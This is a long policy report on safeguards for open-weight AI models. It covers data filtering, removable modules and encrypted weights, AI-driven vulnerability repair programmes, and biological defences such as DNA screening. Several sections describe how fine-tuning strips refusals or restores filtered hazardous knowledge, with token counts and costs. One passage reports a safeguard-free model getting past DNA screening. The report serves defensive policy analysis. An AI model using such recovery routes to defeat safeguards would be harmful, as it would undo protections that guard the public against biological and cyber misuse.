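A government could also filter training data to make models ignorant of a massacre or an opposition party. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, adds that someone who filters or manipulates public data can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. If regulators require filtering, they should publish the list of filtered topics and let outsiders challenge it.

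### Replications and larger models

Anthropic reported a similar but weaker result in August 2025 after removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Ordinary abilities did not fall significantly. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

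Filtering out whole documents is crude because a model could still learn dangerous facts from fragments in the documents that remain, as GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in compute. The token-filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

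Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used some of the removed documents as negative examples, adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With about 1 billion weights, the model needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone (2.1 million tokens against 0.1 million). But 2.1 million tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the text in the original training.

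Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, studied models that predict the building blocks of proteins in much the way a language model predicts words. Such models could help design new pathogens, and the developers of two released biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leave out viral data. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their work on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights. However, restoring the largest model's lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, and the necessary data are mostly public.

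Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging. But Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the "Deep Ignorance" models, so the trend may not hold at that size. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents a filter misses. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from ordinary textbooks, and tests on small models wouldn't show this because those models are too weak to do it.

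Most frontier developers already do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but outsiders have no unfiltered versions of the same models to compare them with. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b, described earlier, did not put back the documents that the filter had removed, so it does not show how well the filter would withstand an attacker who had them.

### Training a model to resist change

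Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a leading version in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that those attacks achieve less. The researchers applied this to weapons knowledge and to refusals, and reported that theirs was the first method to withstand the attacks they considered. Later evaluations found such defences less durable than their developers had reported.

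O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it needs a lot of computing, is delicate to run, and had made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks in earlier tests. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that there has been "more limited progress" in defending open-weight systems than closed ones.

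### Putting skills in removable parts

If a developer filters dangerous material out of its training data, the model will lack skills that vetted defenders may need. Separable modules could avoid this. The developer directs what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a designated group of weights. It then deletes that group from the public version and keeps the full model for approved users.

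Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the marked weights, which the researchers then set to zero. Training took about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general ability. The stripped model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to recover, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after unlearning. The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because unlabelled biology articles still tend to change the marked weights most.

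*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run yields 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering the training data requires a new run for each version. Modular models with up to 5 billion weights behaved much like models trained on filtered data.

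The modules did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels, but the modular model still knew a good deal about the restricted subjects. It knew them as well as a normal model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for a filtered model. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the missing knowledge.

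These methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to three already trained open-weight models, including one with 26 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Parts of these models were already divided into "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. The team added new experts, moved hazardous knowledge into them through further training, deleted them, and used a light round of unlearning to clean up what remained. The 35-billion-weight model's score on a test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

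The paper's summary reports that the score rose only to 42.8 per cent after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. In that procedure, the developer fine-tunes the model with the extra experts still attached and then deletes them, but people who download the public version don't have those experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the stripped model itself, the score reached 63.0 per cent, recovering about 60 per cent of the loss. The fine-tuning text contained no life-science material, so an attacker with biology text would probably recover more.

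### Encrypted weights and locked hardware

A developer could also encrypt the weights before distributing them. A protected area of the user's processor would decrypt them only for approved software, so the user could run the model but not copy or alter it. Nvidia's H100 processors already offer confidential computing, which uses this kind of protected area to hide data and models from the owner of a rented server. Confidential computing works with large language models, but keeping a secret on a company's server is easier than keeping it on hardware that thousands of users own. Researchers with physical access to a machine have repeatedly extracted secrets from the protected area of its processor.

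Locks that rely only on mathematics avoid the need to trust a chip. One such method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but it requires so much extra computation that demonstrations have mostly involved much smaller models.

Either kind of lock removes much of what people want from open weights. A hospital could still run the model without sending its records elsewhere, but researchers could not inspect the model freely, and users could fine-tune it only as the lock allowed. Such a model is closer to a closed model that runs on the customer's machine than to an open one. If one person extracted the weights and posted them, anyone could use the model without the lock.

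### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

The most dangerous knowledge in biology is specialised. Most language model users never need to know how to make a virus more transmissible, and the relevant papers are a small part of the training data. But this knowledge can't be cleanly separated from the rest of biology. In Jin and colleagues' models, biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions on a general test but 57 to 75 per cent of the drop in the score. A filter strict enough to be useful would therefore make a model worse for some doctors and vaccine researchers.

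Hacking depends more on general skill. A model that can read a large program, notice a mistake and test its guess can find flaws for an attacker or for a maintainer fixing them. Removing security papers from the training data would leave most of that ability in place, and removing enough code to destroy it would also ruin the model's ability to program. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b supports this, since the model's failures at hacking came mainly from general weaknesses, not missing facts. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate skills that overlap heavily.

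Test scores can hide this difference. Jin and colleagues cut the 35-billion-weight model's score on a multiple-choice cybersecurity quiz from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent, close to chance, with little effect on general knowledge. But the quiz does not measure whether the model can break into a network, so a regulator should not accept a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release.

### What removable safeguards still achieve

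Refusals are easy to remove, but many users never try. They run the standard version, often inside an app or on a hosting company's servers. Some who ask for something harmful will give up after a refusal. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Refusals also protect people with no bad intentions, such as a teenager using a homework app built on an open-weight model.

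Uncensored variants weaken this protection, and nobody has measured how much misuse the default safeguards prevent. But the largest models are expensive to modify and run, and hosting platforms can make dangerous variants harder to find.

Refusals are more useful when the model's training data has also been filtered. An uncensored variant of such a model will no longer refuse questions about pathogens, but it may lack the knowledge to answer them. Someone would have to collect the missing text and train the model on it before amateurs could benefit. Amateurs account for much of the estimated risk in biology, so even a safeguard that a professional team could defeat may save lives, at least until such a team publishes the modified model.

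### Which safeguards could become release conditions

Filtering the training data is the strongest candidate for biology, but a developer has to decide on it before training starts, because adding it later means training the model again. A regulator would therefore need to announce the requirement well before a model is ready for release, and check the result with a worst-case test. The last column of the table gives judgements based on the evidence above.

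| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost | Known limit | Readiness as a release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other removable defaults | Common in released models; effect on misuse unmeasured | Low | Uncensored variants are easy to download | Ready as a minimum, but should earn no credit in a worst-case test |
| Training-data filtering | Resisted about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning at 6.9 billion weights | Under 1% of training computing, plus some useful text | Fails when the user supplies the information; cheap to reverse with the right data | Ready for biology in new models; unsuitable as the main safeguard against hacking |
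| Filtering plus negative examples | Needed 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, at 1 billion weights | Slight loss of general ability | About 2 million tokens still undid it | Needs tests on larger models |
| Tamper-resistant training | Withstood its developers' own attacks in 2024 | Heavy computing; weaker general performance | Less durable than first reported | Not ready |
| Modules built in during training | Similar to filtering at up to 5 billion weights | About 6% more computing in one small model | Tested at scale only against attackers with little data | Suitable for trials in new models |
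| Removable experts added to a finished model | Large drop in hazardous knowledge at 35 billion weights | Extra training; about 5 points on a general test | Ordinary fine-tuning restored about 60% of the loss | Suitable for trials, with tests on the stripped version |
| Encryption and hardware locks | Commercial chips can protect large models on rented servers | Special hardware; users lose free inspection and modification | One extracted copy defeats every lock | An alternative to open release, not a condition for it |

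## Whether cyber defences can be in place in time

Filtering cannot easily remove hacking skill from a model, so defence against AI-assisted hacking depends on repairing software and limiting the damage when a repair comes too late. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but repairs have not kept up. By 2 November 2026, two days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629 of them.

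### One flaw from discovery to installation

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Defenders have to take such a flaw through five steps, and other recent repairs show how long some of them last:

1. **Discovery:** Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw while scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. People can overlook flaws for decades. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found one in the operating system OpenBSD that was 23 years old.
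2. **Verification:** A specialist reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, who look after the software.
3. **Repair:** The maintainers write and test a patch. As of May 2026, this took two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found.
4. **Release:** The maintainers publish a new version, often without explaining the flaw at first. The developers of Besu, a program that helps run the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, released a fix on 27 July 2026 and the technical details 18 days later, according to Faridi (2026), in *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*.
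5. **Installation:** Device makers add the new version to their products, and owners install the update. By convention, researchers give users about 45 days after a patch appears before they publish the details.

Two weeks to repair a flaw and 45 days to install the patch add up to 59 days. If AI cut the repair to one day, the total would still be 46 days. The two-week average presumably leaves out flaws that had no patch yet, so the typical repair probably takes longer.

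Attackers can be much faster than defenders. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that working attacks came an average of seven days before patches.

AI has sped up finding security flaws the most. It also helps with repair, since many of Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. Verification still needs people, and Anthropic calls human review the slowest step in its own reporting of flaws. AI helps least with installing patches, because a machine's owner has to learn of the update, check that it won't break anything and sometimes switch the machine off.

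Repair goes faster when one organisation controls most of the steps. Mozilla, for example, writes the Firefox browser and sends updates straight to its users. SiliconANGLE reports that two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew, possibly because they all relied on that flaw.

### Who gets a head start

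In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a programme that gives cyber defenders access to its models before others, starting with Mythos Preview. It did not release the model publicly because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. About 50 organisations took part at first, most of which build or maintain essential software.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June, based in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

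OpenAI's Trusted Access programme takes in a wider range of users. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Approved users must still follow OpenAI's terms, which forbid stealing data, making malware and testing other people's systems without permission. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of repairing open-source software and critical infrastructure.

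Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the best tools, and it has only about 200 partners. But a patch to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, so for a short head start it makes sense to choose partners by how many people depend on their code.

The head start was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level in five months, and anyone could download it.

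### How much the programmes have repaired

In about a month, Glasswing's first 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic's update did not give a total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

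The record for open-source software is more detailed. The table compares the May count from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with the November count.

| Flaws that Anthropic reported | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
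| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic added about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

That is probably too pessimistic. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms. But many more reports may follow. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had flagged, and judged 94 per cent of those they reviewed to be real.

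Maintainers may find fewer of them useful, because the firms' figure includes duplicates of known flaws and ones that the maintainers don't plan to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls that the maintainers of the download tool curl received five reports from Mythos, of which one described a genuine vulnerability. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Exaggerated ratings can waste the time of maintainers, who are already the bottleneck.

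Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing details (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). In September, Garrity found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's summary page but only 202 in its detailed ledger. In November, Anthropic lowered some totals after finding that many reports were duplicates (Anthropic (2026), *About this dashboard*). Anthropic also publishes the details of each flaw once the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check more of the record over time.

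Companies repair their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings in over 30,000 codebases as fixed since March. These totals may include many minor problems, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's open-source count. But they suggest that repairs are faster when whoever finds a flaw can also change the code and has paid staff to do it.

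OpenAI's Patch the Planet project tries to give volunteers similar help. SecurityWeek reports that researchers check the findings, remove duplicates and develop patches before anything reaches a maintainer. In the first week, they worked with 19 projects and identified 51 issues, 19 of which they or the maintainers had already fixed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. That is about 37 per cent, compared with Anthropic's 12 per cent, though a week's work on a few well-known projects is a small sample.

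### Why a deadline can speed repair

Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it if nobody has patched it by then. Publication also informs attackers, but without a deadline a vendor can leave its users exposed indefinitely. Commey cites work by the economists Arora, Telang and Xu on how long researchers should give vendors to patch a flaw before publishing it.

A vendor pays for the whole repair but bears only part of the harm from delay. Suppose that finishing a repair in t days costs $900,000/t, because hurrying takes more staff, and that each day of delay costs users $1,000 on average. The best time for everyone together minimises the sum of the two costs:

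t = √(900,000/1,000) = 30 days

If the vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses, through lost customers, it counts each day as costing $250 and takes longer:

t = √(900,000/250) = 60 days

Now suppose the researcher promises to publish the flaw on day 30, after which attacks would cost users $20,000 a day. The vendor would bear $5,000 of that daily cost but save less than $1,000 by taking one more day over the repair, so it finishes by day 30.

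These numbers are invented, but they also show where deadlines fail. A volunteer maintainer has no customers to lose and can't hire more staff. If the repair takes 60 days regardless of the deadline, publishing the flaw on day 30 costs users $600,000 for no gain. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design patches. Deadlines for volunteer maintainers should come with paid help.

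Keeping a flaw secret until it is convenient to fix is also risky, because other people may find it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, and an attacker could have found those too. Keeping flaws secret for a long time becomes riskier as more people get capable models.

A developer could apply the same principle before releasing an open-weight model by scanning widely used software with the model, reporting any flaws and announcing a date for publishing the weights. The deadline would put pressure on many vendors at once, but it would also expose everyone who missed it. The developer should therefore postpone the release if maintainers are making progress and the most serious flaws remain unfixed.

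### Gold Eagle

On 14 July 2026 the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. President Trump had ordered its creation on 2 June. The White House (2026) named the Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA as the main departments involved. Companies take part voluntarily.

Gold Eagle uses VINCE, an existing reporting system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts the reports, removes duplicates and ranks the rest, and analysts then coordinate repairs with vendors. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that CISA wants Gold Eagle to supplement private efforts. Ranking may be its most important function, because FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, expects that agencies may soon face more flaws than they can patch quickly and will have to deal with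 only the worst.

Several experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they doubted the plan. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said the institute's coordination centre had too few analysts, and reports could be delayed for weeks or months without more money. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos, a security executive, thought the private sector was already doing the job well and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Industry groups had started at least three hubs of their own, and nobody had settled how they would work with the government's.

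Companies may also hesitate to take part. A lawyer told American Banker that banks reporting their flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits (Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The government could reduce this problem by limiting how regulators may use the reports.

The experts were more hopeful about the last two steps of the repair. The government knows which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, so it can advise operators what to patch first and what to do when they cannot patch. It could also publicise patches that users have written for old software.

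At launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The government does not appear to have published how many it has helped repair. Moussouris had asked for a baseline at the start because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had worked. The most useful figures would be the median time from report to patch and the share of critical systems with the patch installed.

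### When hurried repairs cause outages

Patching too fast can also do damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

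AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages. Organisations are rushing to patch the flaws it has found, and a patch can break other software. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. This is one official explanation for one outage, and it does not show that rushed patching caused the others.

It does show why an order to patch everything at once could backfire. An organisation can first test an urgent patch on a few machines for a day and keep a way to undo the change. That day adds little to a process that often takes weeks, and it may prevent a faulty patch from shutting down a hospital's systems.

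### Whom a head start misses

A small organisation gains from a head start only if its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates. Installing them is getting harder. *Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Bicer, 2026) reports that Microsoft's release that month alone fixed 570 flaws, 61 of them critical. A school with one part-time technician cannot study each flaw, so it is usually better off with automatic updates, or with services that a specialist company hosts and patches for all its customers.

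Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, receive bug reports faster than they can act on them. More access to a model that finds flaws would make this worse. They need people to check findings and write patches, and Patch the Planet provides them. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort bug reports.

Some equipment can be updated only rarely or not at all. A factory may depend on a machine that engineers can stop only once a year, or on a custom control system whose maker has closed. Operators can't rely on patches to protect such equipment, so they have to keep attackers from reaching it.

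Countries outside the programmes still benefit from repairs to shared software. For example, Anthropic's public list includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source system that many health ministries in Africa and Asia use to manage health data. But each ministry has to install the fix itself, and nobody in the programmes is likely to scan a tax system that one government commissioned for its own use. Developers could give national response teams in those countries access to their models to scan such systems, along with funding for the repairs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so training may also be needed.

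### Measures that work whatever the flaw

Defenders can prepare without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. Anthropic advises organisations to use safer default settings, two-step login and detailed logs, because these help even when a patch is late. Separate networks and offline backups also limit the damage from attacks on unpatched flaws.

Safer programming languages can prevent some flaws. About two-thirds of the 95 catalogue entries on Anthropic's public list concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors automatically, but they do not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The wolfSSL flaw was a failure to check certificates properly, and Besu had security weaknesses even though it is written in Java.

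Incident responders also need a capable model within hours of an attack. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model in July because hosted ones refused its requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved professionals work with fewer restrictions. They could approve national response teams and specialist firms before an emergency, handle urgent requests at any hour and publish how long approval takes. A tested open-weight model on the responders' own machines remains the fallback.

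The times in this table are judgements about a determined organisation with enough money.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it leaves open | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval for incident responders | Faster investigation of any attack | Does not prevent the attack | Weeks to months |
| Second login checks | Make stolen passwords much less useful | Flaws that let an attacker avoid logging in | Months |
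| Offline backups that staff have practised restoring | Recovery after an attacker destroys or locks data | Stolen data stay stolen | Months |
| Network separation | Keeps an intruder away from the most important systems, including ones nobody can patch | Links that staff need for their work | Months for critical systems, years for a whole organisation |
| Paid help for open-source maintainers | Faster checking and repair | Owners who don't install the patch | Months to start, years to clear the backlog |
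| Safer programming languages | Prevent most memory errors | Mistakes in logic | Years |
| Replacing equipment that cannot be updated | Removes the weakest machines | New machines will have flaws too | Years |

If open-weight models stay about five months behind closed ones, only the measures that take months can be ready before they catch up with the next closed model. Defenders can begin all of these measures without knowing what that model will be able to do. Rewriting old software will mostly protect against models not yet built. AI can speed up the rewriting, but people still have to test that the new version does everything the old one did. It therefore makes sense to start with programs that handle data from strangers on the internet.

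## Whether biological defences can be in place in time

Biological defences take longer to build than cyber defences because most of them are physical. A software company can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but a country has to manufacture every vaccine dose, respirator and air filter and get it to the right person or building. Failures are also harder to recover from, because a hospital can restore a wrecked computer from a backup, while a pathogen that escapes control in one city can spread to every continent within weeks.

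Defenders have two advantages. Besides information, a biological attacker needs materials and equipment, which suppliers can refuse to sell. Most measures that protect people from a deliberate epidemic also protect them from a natural one, so the spending isn't wasted if nobody ever attacks.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy much of their synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order and can refuse or report it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. Screening software followed in the mid-2000s, and companies used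 it voluntarily.

On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

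The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for wider rules, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other criticisms that experts made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder but that some key terms, including the minimum length, are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

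Congress could close the largest gap. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to US customers to carry out screening, and would test suppliers with audits and simulated attacks. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. A law would also be harder for the next administration to undo than an executive policy.

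The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. The rules would not reach suppliers with no American customers.

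Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and disclosures that leave it unclear which suppliers fall short, because an attacker could seek those out. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit with its own DNA security programme, but they acknowledge that new laboratory methods mean screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, and that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless somebody updates them.

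SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* supports that worry. It describes how a version of OpenAI's model without safeguards found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient in practice. But screening software is the only part of biological defence that its makers can patch. They could test it against each new closed model and send suppliers an update before an open-weight model is as capable.

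### Finding an outbreak early

If somebody makes and releases a pathogen, the next defence is to detect it quickly. By 2023 the US national wastewater monitoring programme covered about 40 per cent of the population. Most wastewater programmes look for particular known pathogens, using a chemical test for each. Untargeted sequencing instead reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage, so it can reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. It costs more because nearly everything it reads comes from harmless bacteria.

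If infections double every four days, a laboratory that reads ten times as much genetic material can detect a virus when about a tenth as many people are infected. Detection then comes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 days, earlier, and sequencing costs roughly ten times as much.

Sequencing samples from patients can detect a pathogen when fewer people are infected than wastewater monitoring requires, but only once they are ill enough to go to hospital. Wastewater monitoring can detect infections in people who never see a doctor, so the two methods work best together. In November 2024 the British government announced plans to extend a rapid sequencing service for severe respiratory infections from one London hospital to as many as 30 sites.

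Most countries have neither at the scale needed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Adding untargeted sequencing at airports and sewage works that already take samples could take months. A national network with trained analysts and agreed rules for raising the alarm would probably take one to three years. A warning is of little use without equipment ready to hand out.

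### Respirators and cleaner air

Respirators and clean air protect against almost any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of test particles if it fits closely. Reusable rubber respirators cost more but last much longer, both in use and in storage. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic could require.

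The priority is people who have to keep working, such as nurses, power-station operators and lorry drivers. If a country had 20 million of them and reusable respirators cost $30 each, equipping them all would cost $600 million, plus spare filters and fitting. Factories could supply most of the respirators within a year in ordinary times, but once an outbreak starts, every country will want them at once.

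Cleaner air protects people who aren't wearing masks. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus is inversely proportional to the rate at which it is removed, so raising that rate from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration to a third. Cleaner air helps less against someone coughing at close range. Portable filters can raise the removal rate within weeks. Putting two $200 units in each of 3 million classrooms would cost $1.2 billion before electricity and replacement filters. Rebuilding ventilation systems takes decades because owners mostly do it when they renovate.

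Far-ultraviolet light could clean air faster than either. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them at the air above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and the outermost layers of the skin and eye absorb most of it, so these lamps could shine on an occupied room. They have removed more than 90 per cent of airborne microbes in room-sized test chambers, but there is much less evidence that they prevent infections in real buildings. They also produce some ozone, which ventilation has to clear. Governments would need better trials, safety standards and many more lamp factories before these lamps could protect a whole country.

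Partial measures can be enough to shrink an epidemic when they are combined. If each infected person infects three others, an epidemic grows. If respirators and clean air each cut transmission by 45 per cent, that number falls to 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.91, and the epidemic shrinks. With either measure alone, the number would be 1.65, and the epidemic would still grow.

### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines would come later than the other layers of defence. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later. Governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI have since aimed to cut that to 100 days. Even that would be too slow without the other layers. If infections double every four days, one case becomes 33 million in 100 days (2^25), compared with 32 (2^5) if respirators, clean air and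 other precautions stretch the doubling time to 20 days.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that how AI can expand the solutions deserves at least as much attention as how it threatens biosecurity. AI can help design vaccines, but in 2020 companies designed theirs within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and trials, manufacturing and delivery took nearly all the remaining time. Governments can shorten those stages by paying for prototype vaccines against each major family of viruses, agreeing trial plans in advance and keeping factories ready. These preparations take years and cost billions, and the United States has recently cut back. In August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the fastest type to redesign. Stockpiled antiviral drugs could be available on the first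 day of an outbreak, but nobody can be sure they would work against an engineered virus.

### How much AI helps novices

How urgently biological defences are needed depends on how many more people AI enables to make a pathogen. The best evidence is still the trial with 153 novices described earlier, in which AI did not measurably help them complete the main sequence of laboratory tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no scientific instruction. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

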